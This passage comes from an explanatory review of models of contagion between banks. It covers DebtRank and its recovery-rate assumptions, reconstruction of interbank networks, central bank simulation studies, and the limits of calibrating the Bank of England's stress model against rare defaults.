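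So the evidence is good against the assumption that losses before default are zero. It does not support any particular size for them.

### Does DebtRank overstate losses?

Some of the strongest criticism of DebtRank comes from researchers who helped to develop it. In *Distress propagation in complex networks*, Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues (2015) object that even tiny changes in a bank's equity, such as those from daily market movements, have a sizeable effect on its creditors in the model. A bank that has lost 2% of its buffer is hardly more likely to default than before, but under the linear rule with zero recovery its creditors write off 2% of their claims.

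In a network with loops, these small write-downs can come back to the bank where they started and cause more. Bardoscia and colleagues use a matrix of each bank's claims on the others, divided by that bank's own buffer. They prove that if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1, any shock, however small, will grow until at least one bank defaults. They suggest that regulators monitor this eigenvalue, but regulators would need other indicators too, because losses can be large even when it is low. The star has no loops, so its eigenvalue is zero, but a shock of 5 still wipes out four banks.

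The recovery rate may be an even bigger problem than the linear rule. *Network Valuation in Financial Systems* (Barucca, Bardoscia and colleagues, 2016) shows that DebtRank's write-downs equal creditors' expected losses only if two conditions hold. Each bank's further losses before its debts fall due must be equally likely to take any value between zero and its original buffer, and creditors must recover nothing from a bank that defaults.

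After the shock of 5, the hub has a buffer of 5 left. If it can lose anything from 0 to 10 more, it has a 50% chance of defaulting, hence the 50% write-down. But even if it lost the full 10, it would have 135 to cover debts of 140, so its creditors would get back at least 96% of their money. With the same 50% chance of default but a recovery rate determined by the Eisenberg–Noe payment rule, each small bank should expect to lose about 0.09 instead of 5, and the total loss of equity is 5.4 instead of 25. Even if the hub had to pay its outside creditors first, the total would be only 6.25.

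In this example, almost all of DebtRank's amplification comes from assuming that creditors recover nothing, and very little from counting losses before default. These are separate assumptions, and the Basel figure supports only the second. Low recovery rates are defensible in the short run, because bankruptcy is slow and costly and creditors may fear the worst when they cannot see what a bank owns. Visentin and colleagues point to the uncertainty after Lehman's failure about how much its creditors would get back. But an assumption that suits a short panic is a poor basis for estimating creditors' final losses.

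DebtRank sometimes produces small estimates. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (2026) applies it to detailed data on euro-area banks. Most of the values for credit risk are below 2%, and the largest is about 5%, for one bank's effect on the market for long-term credit. Each value measures the impact of a single bank, so these results are not comparable with those from shocking every bank at once.

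### Models between the two extremes

To soften the linear rule, Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues add one parameter, $\alpha$. If a bank has lost a share $h$ of its buffer, its probability of default is

$$p = h\,e^{\alpha(h-1)}$$

and its creditors write down their claims by the same share. With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary DebtRank. As $\alpha$ becomes very large, creditors lose nothing until the bank's buffer is completely gone, as in a default cascade with zero recovery. In between, small losses have little effect and larger ones have an increasingly severe effect. By the formula, transmission becomes substantial when the bank has about $1/\alpha$ of its buffer left. (The paper describes $1/\alpha$ as the share lost, which does not fit its own formula.)

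For the shock of 5 to the star, the total loss of equity falls quickly as $\alpha$ rises:

| $\alpha$ | Write-down on claims against the hub | Total loss of equity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 30% | 17.1 |
| 2 | 18% | 12.4 |
| 5 | 4% | 6.6 |

The same researchers found an even sharper effect in networks of 183 European banks. For 2008, low values of $\alpha$ led to the loss of more than 90% of all equity, while high values combined with small shocks led to almost no loss. The smaller the shock, the more abrupt the change from one outcome to the other. They left estimating $\alpha$ to regulators and practitioners, and without an estimate the model can give nearly any loss between these extremes. However, the banks were more fragile in 2008 than in later years at every value of $\alpha$ they tried, which makes this qualitative finding more trustworthy than any of the loss figures.

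Network valuation models replace the arbitrary curve with a calculation. In the general framework of Barucca and colleagues, a claim is worth its face value multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the debtor's equity. Different formulas for this number reproduce Eisenberg–Noe, Rogers–Veraart, a default cascade with fixed recovery, and repeated DebtRank. Their own preferred version takes the Eisenberg–Noe payment rule and applies it before the debts fall due, when nobody knows what the banks' outside assets will be worth on the day:

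$$\text{value per unit of claim} = 1-(\text{probability of default})+(\text{expected recovery})$$

Expected recovery weights what creditors would get back in each case of default by the probability of that case. The user has to specify how much outside assets are likely to fluctuate and how long it is until the debts mature. As the time to maturity approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary Eisenberg–Noe rule.

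Uncertainty can raise or lower losses. Barucca and colleagues tested a ring of three banks. For small shocks, valuing claims in advance gave larger network losses than Eisenberg–Noe, because solvent banks might still fail. For large shocks, it gave smaller losses, because banks that looked insolvent might still recover. This counts against Visentin and colleagues' claim that greater uncertainty leads to greater losses. It also weakens their hope that better data about the network would bring losses down to the Eisenberg–Noe level, since the future value of a mortgage portfolio would be uncertain even if everyone knew exactly who owed what.

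*Endogenous distress contagion in a dynamic interbank model* (2022) models banks over time and derives today's write-downs from the current probability of future defaults. This approach needs no separate rule for how creditors react, but it still needs realistic assumptions about the banks' future losses.

### Which observations would settle it

Comparing a model's total loss with the total in a real crisis would not be enough to choose its parameters. On the star, ordinary DebtRank with 60% recovery and non-linear DebtRank with zero recovery and $\alpha$ at about 1.8 both give a total loss of 13 after a shock of 5. But if the hub loses 10, the first gives 26 and all four small banks survive, while the second gives 30 and all four fail. *Leveraging the network*, a 2015 paper that builds a stress test on DebtRank, acknowledges that estimating the correct rule requires data on both default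 probabilities and recovery rates.

The link between equity and default is the easier of the two to study. DebtRank's linear rule implies that a bank that has lost half its buffer has a 50% chance of defaulting. If records showed that only 5% of such banks defaulted before their debts fell due, $\alpha$ would have to be about 4.6. The total loss in the star would then be 7 with zero recovery and 5.8 with 60% recovery, both much closer to the Eisenberg–Noe result than to that of ordinary DebtRank.

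Fink, Krüger and colleagues (2016) estimated a link of this kind and built a contagion model on it. Slides by Krüger (2016), of Germany's central bank, give the equation:

$$PD_{i,t}=F\big(a+b\,\ln C_{i,t-1}\big),\qquad F(z)=\frac{e^z}{1+e^z}$$

$PD_{i,t}$ is the probability that bank $i$ fails in period $t$, and $C_{i,t-1}$ is its Tier 1 capital ratio (a regulatory measure of equity relative to the riskiness of assets) in the previous period. The data determine $a$ and $b$. This is clearly better than assuming a straight line, although a relationship estimated mostly in calm years may not hold in a panic.

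Market prices could also help, since the cost of insuring a bank's debt against default reflects the losses traders expect. But traders may overlook contagion. *Pricing of debt and equity in a financial network with comonotonic endowments* (2018) cites an empirical study by Siebenbrunner and Sigmund that concluded interbank markets do not price it in. If so, market prices can show how large mark-to-market losses are likely to be, but they understate the risk that a valuation model is supposed to measure.

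Modelers need two sets of data on recovery rates, because what creditors eventually get back from a failed bank may differ greatly from what they expected in the week it failed. The eventual figure belongs in a model of final losses, and the expected figure belongs in a model of write-downs during the crisis.

A regulator would also need to know what kinds of claims make up the links. An overnight loan leaves almost no time for further losses before repayment, so Eisenberg–Noe is a reasonable approximation. A ten-year derivative that the bank revalues every day can lose much of its value long before any default. The same two banks may have both kinds of contract with each other, so even a well-estimated single value of $\alpha$ is unlikely to be right for the whole network.

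## What have studies of real bank networks found?

Central banks began running contagion models on their own countries' banks in the late 1990s, usually simulating default cascades with a fixed recovery rate. Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, reviewed more than 15 such studies and concluded that contagious defaults are unlikely but could bring down a substantial part of a banking system. Researchers have since gained much better data on who owes what to whom, but they still don't know how large contagion is, because the largest estimates depend on assumptions about how banks react to trouble.

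### Failing one bank at a time

Researchers usually assume that one bank fails for reasons outside the model and trace the resulting default cascade at a chosen recovery rate. They then repeat this with a different bank.

Most of these studies report the share of the banking system's total assets held by banks that fail by contagion. This share can look much more alarming than the amplification ratio, because a failed bank with assets of 100 counts as 100 even if its creditors lose only 1. The table shows the worst cases in the review.

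| Country | Worst case, share of banking assets | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 76% | No guarantees, no offsetting of mutual debts |
| Germany | 15% | The state and other banks honour their guarantees |
| Netherlands | About 75% | All European banks outside the country fail together |
| Netherlands | 7% | One Dutch bank fails |
| Belgium | 20% | One bank fails |
| Italy | 16% | One bank fails |
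| United Kingdom | 16% | One bank fails |

Studies of Hungary and Switzerland and an early study of Sweden found little contagion. Studies of the United States and Denmark also found little, but they covered only overnight loans.

Upper dismisses the two highest figures as events with a probability of zero. The German figure, from a 2004 study by Upper and Worms, fell from 76% to less than 10% when they let banks offset the debts they owed each other. Anyone using such a model therefore needs to know whether a court would allow this offsetting, and who gets paid first when a bank fails. Many of the studies assume that a failed bank pays its depositors before other banks, and most of them did not check whether this was true in the country concerned.

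Recovery rates matter as much, and past failures give little guidance on them. In US bank failures of the mid-1980s, losses averaged 30% of the failed bank's assets, plus 10% in legal and administrative costs. Creditors of the German bank Herstatt, which collapsed in 1974, had recovered 72% of their claims 25 years later. When the international bank BCCI failed, its creditors reportedly expected to lose almost everything, but they eventually got back about half.

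The word "unlikely" in the review's conclusion is mostly a judgement, because few of the studies estimated the probability of the first failure. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, although Herstatt's collapse arguably came close to causing such a failure. But almost three-quarters of the 104 bank failures in a 1995 study involved a bailout, so the historical record doesn't show whether contagion is weak or rescues prevented it.

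Leaving out derivatives and foreign banks also leads these studies to underestimate contagion, while ignoring rescues and the offsetting of debts leads them to overestimate it. Nobody has established which effect is larger.

### Shocks that hit many banks at once

Most banking crises begin with a shock to several banks rather than the failure of one. In *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2002) modelled such shocks for Austria. They simulated movements in interest rates, exchange rates, share prices and the business cycle, and calculated how each combination would affect every bank's buffer. They then applied the Eisenberg–Noe payment rule to the debts between banks to separate the banks that failed through their own losses from those that failed only because other banks did not pay.

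The later journal version of *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, which covers all Austrian banks, found that similarity between banks' portfolios created more system-wide risk than contagion did. Contagion was rare but could still wipe out a major part of the system. "Rare" has a clearer meaning here than in most of the other studies because the shocks came from a probability distribution. According to Upper, results hardly changed while bankruptcy costs stayed below 10%, but above that level contagion became much more frequent and severe.

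Two studies of Sweden show how much the choice of shock can matter. Both used reports of the 15 largest exposures of each of the four biggest banks. Blavarg and Nimander (2002) assumed that one major debtor failed at a time, and none of the four banks failed as a result, although one lost all its core capital on currency trades. Frisell and colleagues (2007) drew failures from estimated default probabilities and allowed the banks' fortunes to move together. With a recovery rate of 60%, contagion followed in about half of the cases in which one of the four failed. The studies cover different years and somewhat different exposures, so the choice of shock may not explain all of the difference in results. But a bank that has just lost money on the same property loans as its debtor is clearly more likely to fail when that debtor defaults.

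### When nobody knows who owes what

Many researchers had to guess the debts between individual banks because balance sheets give only each bank's total lending to other banks and total borrowing from them. For a hundred banks, that means estimating up to 9,900 exposures from 200 totals.

The standard solution was maximum entropy, which spreads each bank's lending as evenly as the totals allow. If $a_i$ is what bank $i$ lends in total, $l_j$ is what bank $j$ borrows and $T$ is the sum of all interbank loans, the first guess for the loan from $i$ to $j$ is

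$$x_{ij}=\frac{a_i\,l_j}{T}$$

This makes banks lend to themselves, so the researcher sets those entries to zero and then rescales the rows and columns in turn until they match the totals again. The method is appealing because it adds no information beyond the balance sheets. But in the resulting network almost every bank lends to almost every other, whereas real banks deal with a limited set of partners. In Germany, for example, small banks mostly deal with large ones and not with each other.

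In a small example of what can go wrong, four banks each lend 10 to other banks and borrow 10 from them, and each has a buffer of 3. Under maximum entropy, each bank lends 3.3 to each of the other three. The same totals fit two separate pairs, in which each bank lends 10 to its partner, or a ring, in which each bank lends 10 to the next. The table shows how many further banks fail after the first.

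| Recovery rate | Maximum entropy | Two pairs | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 10% and 70% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Below 10% | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If the true network consists of the two pairs, maximum entropy misses the contagion at moderate recovery rates because it spreads the loss thinly enough for every bank to survive. At very low recovery rates it exaggerates the contagion because it adds links between the pairs that don't exist.

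Italian banks report all their loans to each other, so Mistrulli (2011), in *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market*, could run the same simulations on the actual network and on a maximum-entropy reconstruction of it. Upper reports that, for data from the end of 2003, the reconstruction understated contagion when recovery rates were high and overstated it when they were low. A Belgian comparison also found that maximum entropy overstated contagion at low recovery rates, though the actual data there left out smaller exposures. In a Dutch comparison, maximum entropy understated contagion. Researchers therefore cannot correct the results by adjusting them all upwards or all downwards.

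In *Reconstruction methods for networks*, Squartini, Caldarelli and colleagues (2018) describe more than a dozen alternatives, including Bayesian ones that produce many possible networks instead of one. They warn that the usual assumption of statistical homogeneity, that the known part of a network is representative of the rest, limits accuracy because real networks are very uneven.

The minimum-density method is the opposite extreme from maximum entropy. It assumes that links are costly to maintain, so it looks for the fewest links that can carry all the lending and puts the largest possible loan on each of the most probable ones. In stress tests by its developers, it overstated contagion while maximum entropy understated it, so they suggest using the two results as a range. The range is useful, but the true figure can fall outside it. In the example with four banks, the pairs and the ring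 both use four links, the minimum possible. If the banks actually lend in pairs but the method picks the ring, then at a recovery rate of 5% both ends of the range are three further failures, while the true figure is one. Mistrulli's results at low recovery rates also show that maximum entropy does not always give the lower end.

### What survives reconstruction

Any measure that depends only on each bank's totals, such as Glasserman and Young's contagion index, survives completely.

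Estimates of total risk based on banks' balance sheets are most reliable in calm periods. *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) compares the risk in observed networks with the risk a maximum-entropy model predicts from the banks' balance sheets. The two totals were usually compatible but differed significantly after Lehman's default and after the European Central Bank's very long-term loans to banks in 2012. The model was therefore least reliable when regulators would most want to use it. Duarte and Jones also found their tenfold gap between networks that fit the same US balance sheets in a crisis period, late 2008.

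Models based on reconstructed links do not give reliable figures for individual banks. In the same comparison, a bank's position in the network typically made it more or less risky than its balance sheet implied, so such a model should not determine a single bank's capital requirement.

Rankings of banks by the danger they pose are harder to judge. In Upper's own work on German data, some banks ranked as dangerous however the model was specified, but little similar evidence had been published elsewhere. This makes a shortlist of banks to inspect more credible than any estimate of the damage they would cause, but the list might change if actual exposures replaced the estimated ones. Actual exposures can also reveal dangers that a ranking by size would miss. A Mexican study that used supervisors' reports found that the failure of some small banks could bring down other banks, though not big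 ones.

### Estimating contagion from Canadian data

Hałaj and Hipp (2024), in *Decomposing Systemic Risk*, avoid choosing a rule for how losses spread. They estimate the strength of contagion from how 11 Canadian banks' capital ratios moved together between 2007 and 2023. In simplified notation, their model is

$$\Delta\lambda_t=(I-C_t)^{-1}\,(S_t u_t+v_t)$$

Here $\Delta\lambda_t$ is the change in each bank's ratio of equity to illiquid assets, $u_t$ contains shocks common to all banks, $S_t$ measures each bank's exposure to those shocks, and $v_t$ contains shocks to single banks. $C_t$ measures how strongly a change at one bank directly affects the others, and the inverse adds up the effects of all later rounds. If two banks each pass on 20% of any change to the other, a shock of 1 to either bank produces changes that add up to 1.25, so the model's measure of contagion is 25%. This measure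 is in capital ratios, so it is not an amplification ratio in dollars.

The difficulty is that two banks' ratios can fall together either because one hurt the other or because the same thing hurt both. Hałaj and Hipp separate the two by assuming that contagion follows known networks, such as loans and derivatives between the banks, while common shocks affect each bank in proportion to its holdings. They then look for the coefficients that best explain the variances and covariances of the banks' ratios. Three of their assumptions do much of the work:

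- All assets of one type respond equally to a common shock, so a specialist lender's mortgages lose the same percentage as those of a large, diversified bank.
- Shocks to single banks are independent of each other. If something outside the model's eight types of common shock hits two banks, the model may count the result as contagion.
- Investors' fears spread along a network estimated from share prices. But two banks' shares may move together because the banks own similar assets, and the model would then attribute some of the effect of common exposures to contagion.

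By this measure, contagion was highest around the financial crisis. It then declined until 2016, rose again in 2017 when depositors ran on the mortgage lender Home Trust, and had fallen to its lowest level by the end of the period. For most of the period, contagion contributed more to the variation in the banking system's capital ratio than common exposures did, the opposite of the Austrian result. But the Austrian study counts defaults, while the Canadian one also includes small changes at healthy banks. For the six largest banks, risks specific to one bank became less important over time and common exposures became more important. Hałaj and Hipp suspect that the stricter Basel III capital and liquidity rules made individual banks safer but also more alike. They did not test this explanation.

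The working paper gives no standard errors or confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how much of a rise or fall is noise. Much of it probably is, because the model relies on estimated exposures. Detailed data on exposures between the banks are quarterly, and Hałaj and Hipp interpolate them to get monthly figures. They had no such data for the years before July 2012, so they projected later exposures backwards using the growth of each bank's total assets. The crisis peak therefore depends on projected exposures. In addition, most of the large movements in the crisis were increases in capital ratios. If several banks raised capital in response to the same pressure, the model could have misclassified this as contagion.

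Each estimate also draws mainly on about four years of data centred on its date. An estimate for 2007 therefore uses data from during and after the Lehman crisis, which a supervisor in 2007 would not have had. This weakens the suggestion that such estimates could provide early warnings.

The accounts of which channel mattered most also differ. The working paper names derivatives, short-term placements and investor sentiment as the leading channels during the crisis, while a policy brief on the same research, *Decomposing systemic risk* (Hałaj and Hipp, 2024), names investor sentiment as the main one. The broad decline in contagion since the crisis is the most credible result, because it is large and does not depend on separating the channels. This finding might help a supervisor decide where to look next but would not justify a specific limit on derivatives.

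### Actual exposures in the euro area

*Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (September 2023), by five researchers at the European Central Bank, combines several confidential datasets to map the links between the euro area's 114 largest banking groups as of June 2021. The map has separate layers for long-term loans, short-term loans, the banks' holdings of each other's shares and bonds, short-term funding backed by securities, and investments in the same outside securities.

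These data largely remove the need to guess who has lent to whom. They also show when loans fall due, and they combine each group's subsidiaries, so a loan to a subsidiary counts as exposure to the whole group. Separate layers matter because the most dangerous bank in the long-term loan layer is not the most dangerous in the securities layer. Adding the layers together hides such differences and can count overlapping investments twice.

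The map has no layer for derivatives, the contracts behind the Basel Committee's figure for mark-to-market losses in the crisis. It also leaves out links through smaller banks, foreign banks, and lenders such as money market funds. Because it covers a single date, it cannot show how banks would change their lending as a crisis approached. Even a perfect map would not contain recovery rates, which the researchers set to zero in their DebtRank calculations.

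The results still depend heavily on the channel. One bank's failure affected up to 10% of the market for short-term funding backed by securities, about twice the maximum for long-term loans. In the funding market, DebtRank tracks shortages of cash instead of losses of equity. The researchers note that the 10% figure ignores the securities lenders hold as collateral, which they could sell to raise cash.

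### What fire sales and withdrawn funding add

Fire sales can multiply losses because banks operate with little equity. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 and equity of 5 loses 1. To get its equity back to 5% of its assets, it has to sell 19, shrinking its assets from 99 to 80. If these sales push down the price of a bond by 2% and other banks hold 100 of that bond, they lose 2 in total, twice the original loss, even if none of the banks has lent to another.

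*Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* includes such reactions in a second model on the same map. One bank fails, and its creditors write off their claims. If a creditor's capital ratio falls below 10%, or its cash falls below a set share of its deposits and short-term debts, it first stops renewing short-term loans to other banks. If that is not enough to restore both minimums, it sells securities, which lowers their prices for everyone. If it is still below either minimum afterwards, the model counts it as having defaulted.

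Most of the 114 initial failures caused no others. A few caused one or two, a smaller group caused 10 to 15, and one bank's failure caused 43. In that case, the banks that defaulted held more than half of the system's capital. The dangerous banks all came from five countries, and some of them were small.

The 43 defaults are evidence that large amplification is possible on a real network, but weak evidence of its size. Many of the 43 banks might still have been able to pay their debts, since a bank can be solvent with less capital than its regulator requires. The researchers also had to assume how far sales would lower prices. The simulation also included withdrawals of short-term loans, so the published results do not show how many of the banks would have defaulted without fire sales.

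The results also depend heavily on the cash requirement, which the researchers set at 5% of deposits and short-term debts in the main simulation. At 20%, each of the ten most dangerous banks brought down about 75 others, which together held around 80% of the system's capital. The researchers think these ten results were similar because of the structure of the network. Another possible reason is that many banks held less cash than the 20% requirement to begin with, in which case the model would have treated them as distressed before any bank failed.

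Withdrawals of funding can have large effects even without fire sales. In a Swiss simulation by Müller (2006), described by Upper, all banks demanded repayment of their loans to each other at once. Banks holding almost 90% of the system's assets ran out of cash, but banks holding just under 5% became insolvent. A central bank could have prevented much of this by lending freely against good assets, but it could not have restored money lost on bad debts.

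These large figures are consistent with the small direct effects. The smaller estimates cover what creditors lose on their claims, while the larger ones also include the effects of what banks do to protect themselves. A small loss can set off a large reaction if it pushes a bank below a limit. The distinction matters for policy because a cap on loans between banks can stop one failure from wiping out a creditor's buffer but does little to protect two banks that own the same bonds.

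## Can a model of rare crises be calibrated?

The largest estimates of contagion depend on how far prices fall when many banks sell at once, and on how much creditors recover from a failed bank. Regulators can measure buffers every quarter, and exposures where banks report them, but they can observe recovery rates, joint defaults and price falls under forced selling only in a crisis.

A model's good fit to data from calm years is no evidence that it predicts crises correctly. In the five-bank star, each small bank has a buffer of 5 and a claim of 10 on the hub. One modeler might assume that creditors of a failed hub recover 40%, and another that they recover 60%. The first model predicts that all four small banks would fail if the hub did, and the second predicts that none would. As long as the hub survives, both models match every balance sheet, so twenty more calm years of data would not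 help anyone choose between them.

### A model of seven UK banks

Covi and Škrinjarić (2025), in *Measuring the stability of the banking system*, a Bank of England working paper, built an unusually detailed model of this kind. It covers seven banking groups, including HSBC, Barclays and Lloyds, which had £6.3 trillion of assets in early 2024. Confidential supervisory data show whom each bank lent to and who funded it in every quarter from the start of 2015 to early 2024. For each quarter, they simulated the following year 10,000 times:

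1. They drew at random which companies, financial firms and governments default. Borrower $j$ defaults if a random number $\xi_j$ exceeds a threshold $x_j$, chosen so that $P(\xi_j > x_j)$ equals the borrower's estimated default probability. Correlations between the random numbers make some borrowers default together.
2. They subtracted the losses from each bank's capital and added its operating income, which is lower in bad simulations. Defaulting firms also withdraw their deposits, so the same event drains the bank's cash.
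3. They let banks and their funders react. If a bank's core capital (mostly shareholders' equity) falls below 10% of its risk-weighted assets, or its leverage passes a limit, other firms withdraw short-term funding. Banks borrow what they can and sell securities to raise cash or cut leverage, which lowers prices for everyone. They also write down claims on any of the seven that have failed. This step runs twice.
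4. They counted a bank as defaulting if its core capital was below 7% of risk-weighted assets, its leverage was above 31, or it had run out of liquid assets.

The average yearly default probability, weighted by bank size, was 0.43% without the reactions in step 3 and 0.70% with them. The loss that the banks together had a 1% chance of exceeding within a year averaged £95 billion. About £71 billion of this was first-round loss after income, £23 billion came from fire sales, and only £40 million came from the banks' claims on each other. The amplification ratio at this point of the distribution is therefore about 1.3.

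The £40 million is the most trustworthy of these figures because it hardly depends on crisis data. The seven banks' loans to each other and holdings of each other's securities never exceeded about 0.02% of their assets, or £1.2 billion. Even if creditors recovered nothing, the loss would be small next to £95 billion. But the model leaves out derivatives, which make up 6% of the banks' assets and 11% of their liabilities.

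The paper's abstract attributes "approximately one third" of default risk to amplification, but the full text gives 37%. The two rounded averages imply 39%, which differs from 37% only because of rounding. The "one third" is probably an average of the shares in separate periods, since the ten yearly shares average 33%. Banks' reactions accounted for 58% of default risk in 2021 but slightly reduced it in early 2024, when selling securities lowered banks' leverage by more than the resulting losses raised it. The share therefore varies too much for either one third or 37% to be carried over to the next crisis.

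### Where the crisis inputs come from

Running 10,000 simulations gives precise estimates, but only of what the model's inputs imply. The table shows where those inputs come from.

| Input | Source | What the source lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures, capital and cash | Supervisory reports | Derivatives |
| Joint defaults | How estimated default probabilities moved together in 2015–24 | A banking crisis |
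| Losses after a default | Banks' own estimates | Recoveries when many borrowers fail at once |
| Price falls | Past trading volumes and returns | Sales as large as the simulated ones |
| Funding withdrawals | A rule based on capital and leverage | Runs on banks that still meet the limits |

The last gap is real. Clients withdrew around 10% of Credit Suisse's assets before its rescue in March 2023, although the bank was still solvent.

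Covi and Škrinjarić also simulated a severe recession by raising borrowers' average default probability to 2.5%, but they left correlations and losses after default at their usual levels. They acknowledge in a footnote that both should rise under stress, so the estimate may be too low.

*Measuring banking resilience to adverse outcomes*, a later blog post by Covi and Škrinjarić (2026), shows how much such choices can matter. They raised losses after default as well, and the peak was 6.6%. Other things must have changed too, because the figure for 2015 rose from about 1.2% to 1.8%, a revision more than twice as large as the average effect of banks' reactions. The post also renames the measure as the likelihood of falling below minimum requirements, which is more accurate because a bank with core capital of 6.9% can usually still pay its debts.

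According to the 2025 paper, a regulator could keep this probability near 1% in a severe recession by raising banks' capital ratios by two percentage points. According to the 2026 figures, the same increase would only lower the probability from 6.6% to about 4.6%. In both versions, extra capital reduces risk much more in a recession than in normal times. That is a useful argument for building up capital early, but the regulator can't use either version to decide how much to require.

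### How many years of data would it take?

The obvious test is to count defaults. Over 70 bank-years (seven banks for ten years), the model predicts 0.30 defaults when it leaves out banks' reactions and 0.49 when it includes them. None of the seven banks defaulted. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is 74% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher, so the absence of defaults favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.2.

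The paper translates 0.70% into one bank default every 143 years, but that is the rate for a single bank. Seven such banks would have a default about every 20 years. Weighting by size also makes the rate too low for counting defaults, because it gives most weight to the largest banks. The simple average with reactions is about 1.07%, which implies 0.75 expected defaults in 70 bank-years, so a record of no defaults is unsurprising at that rate too.

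A standard formula gives the number of bank-years needed to tell a default rate $p_0$ from a higher rate $p_1$:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The two constants mean that the test wrongly rejects the lower rate 5% of the time and detects the higher rate 80% of the time. For 0.43% and 0.70%, $n$ is about 4,340, and exact versions of the test require slightly more. Seven banks would need over 600 years to produce roughly 4,400 bank-years of data, and banking would have to stay the same throughout.

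Even that assumes independence. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, show what a record without defaults can rule out. With confidence $\gamma$, the default probability is at most

$$1-(1-\gamma)^{1/n}$$

For 70 bank-years and 95% confidence, the upper limit on the default probability is 4.2%, six times the model's higher estimate. Correlation between defaults raises the limit, because a period without defaults may only mean that no shared shock occurred. In one of Pluto and Tasche's examples, 300 borrowers with no defaults give a limit of 0.99% if defaults are independent and 2.78% if the correlation between borrowers' fortunes is 12%, the lowest value the Basel rules allowed for corporate loans.

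### Testing the model against market prices

Defaults are too rare to test the estimates against, so Covi and Škrinjarić compared them with default probabilities derived from share prices, which were available for five of the seven banks. These probabilities came from a commercial version of the Merton model, which assumes that a firm defaults when its assets fall below its debts and estimates the chance of this from the price and volatility of its shares. From 2015 to 2023, the market-based probabilities averaged 0.39%, and those from the Bank of England model without banks' reactions averaged 0.36%.

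The averages agree much better than the yearly figures do:

| Default probability | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From share prices | 0.20% | 0.77% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.16% | 1.25% | 0.36% | 0.25% | 0.19% |
| Model, without reactions | 0.60% | 0.50% | 0.23% | 0.26% | 0.29% | 0.48% | 0.24% | 0.37% | 0.24% |
| Model, with reactions | 1.10% | 0.86% | 0.46% | 0.55% | 0.49% | 0.81% | 0.69% | 0.90% | 0.63% |

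The typical gap between the first two rows is about 0.22 percentage points, more than half the average level, but the gaps nearly cancel out across years. A model that gave 0.36% every year would have matched the average equally well.

The comparison also doesn't support the contagion part of the model. The abstract describes the 0.7% estimate as consistent with market estimates, but only the version that leaves out banks' reactions matches them closely. With reactions included, the average for the same five banks is 0.72%, almost twice the market figure. This suggests that the model overestimates the risk of contagion if share prices reflect that risk, but if they don't, the comparison cannot test this part of the model.

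Share prices have their own biases. In 2020, regulators restricted dividends, which left banks with more capital and made them safer. But the restrictions also pushed down banks' share prices, which raises the risk estimated by a Merton model. *Beyond the Sum of Its Parts* (Covi and Škrinjarić, 2025), a short summary of the research, says that market estimates "overshoot" in stress periods. The dividend effect supports this to some extent, but "overshoot" also treats the contagion model as the standard when the comparison is supposed to test that model. In spring 2020, nobody knew how the pandemic would end, and 1.25% may have been a reasonable estimate.

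A back-test against another model's estimate can still catch gross errors. If the Bank of England model had given 5% or 0.01%, something would probably have been wrong with it. Such a test can also show where two methods disagree, and here it drew attention to the dividend restrictions. But agreement supports the model only if the other estimate is accurate, and nobody has checked that estimate against enough bank failures either. The two models also define default differently. When Covi and Škrinjarić moved their capital threshold from 6% to 10%, the average default probability with reactions rose from 0.59% to 2.33%, so a modeler could create or remove a match just by choosing the threshold.

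### Near misses, judgement and extrapolation

Near misses are more common than failures, but the actions that prevented a failure also distort the record. The pandemic is weaker evidence than it seems that UK banks can withstand a deep recession, because their average core capital ratio rose from 14.2% to 15.8% during it, largely because of dividend restrictions. Covi and Škrinjarić estimate that the default probability in 2020–21 would otherwise have been 0.32 percentage points higher. Evidence from near misses and past failures also goes out of date. A model of bank runs based on the US bank IndyMac, where depositors withdrew 7.5% of deposits in a week in 2008, would have been far too slow for Silicon Valley Bank, where they withdrew 25% in a day in 2023.

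Expert judgement is better at ranking borrowers than at setting the level of risk. Pluto and Tasche argue that when banks assign borrowers who have never defaulted to rating grades, one may believe the order of the grades is right, but information about the absolute default probabilities is missing. Formal statistics still require judgement. Tasche (2011) says in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* that banks and supervisors often argue about which confidence level to use. A Bayesian estimate avoids that choice but needs a prior, meaning a view of which default rates are plausible before seeing the data. From the 70 bank-years without a default, someone who starts by treating all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely would estimate 1.4%, while someone who starts by ruling out anything above 1% would estimate 0.44%. The difference between the two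 estimates is over three times as large as the effect of banks' reactions in the model.

Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the largest observed losses and extend it to losses that nobody has seen. The result depends on the shape of the curve. In the Bank of England model, the banks have a 5% chance of losing more than £35 billion and a 1% chance of losing more than £95 billion. An exponential curve through these two points gives a one-in-a-thousand loss of about £180 billion, while a heavy-tailed power-law curve gives almost £400 billion. The banks' core capital was about £245 billion in early 2024, so as a group they would have capital left after the smaller loss but not after the larger one.

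Estimating price falls involves a similar extrapolation. The Bank of England model uses price estimates based on ordinary trading, for sales of £10 million to £100 million of a security. In its one-in-a-hundred case for 2020, the banks sell about £460 billion of securities, which is 44% or 69% of their holdings, depending on which of the paper's two figures for holdings is used. No trading data cover sales close to that size. Fukker, Kaijser and colleagues (2024), in a later version of the research behind these price estimates, found that assuming the same price response for all securities, rather than estimating responses separately, could more than double the estimated losses. They also found that losses in the tail could be three times the average.

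### Pooling banks and testing against real failures

Pooling many banks seems the most direct way to reach 4,400 bank-years. Its main bias comes from treating very different banks as equally risky. Covi and Škrinjarić cite default rates for 2020–21 of about 0.5% for financial institutions worldwide and 0.3% for US commercial banks. The choice of pool therefore matters almost as much as whether the model includes banks' reactions. These default rates also count actual failures, after any government support, while the model counts breaches of capital and liquidity limits.

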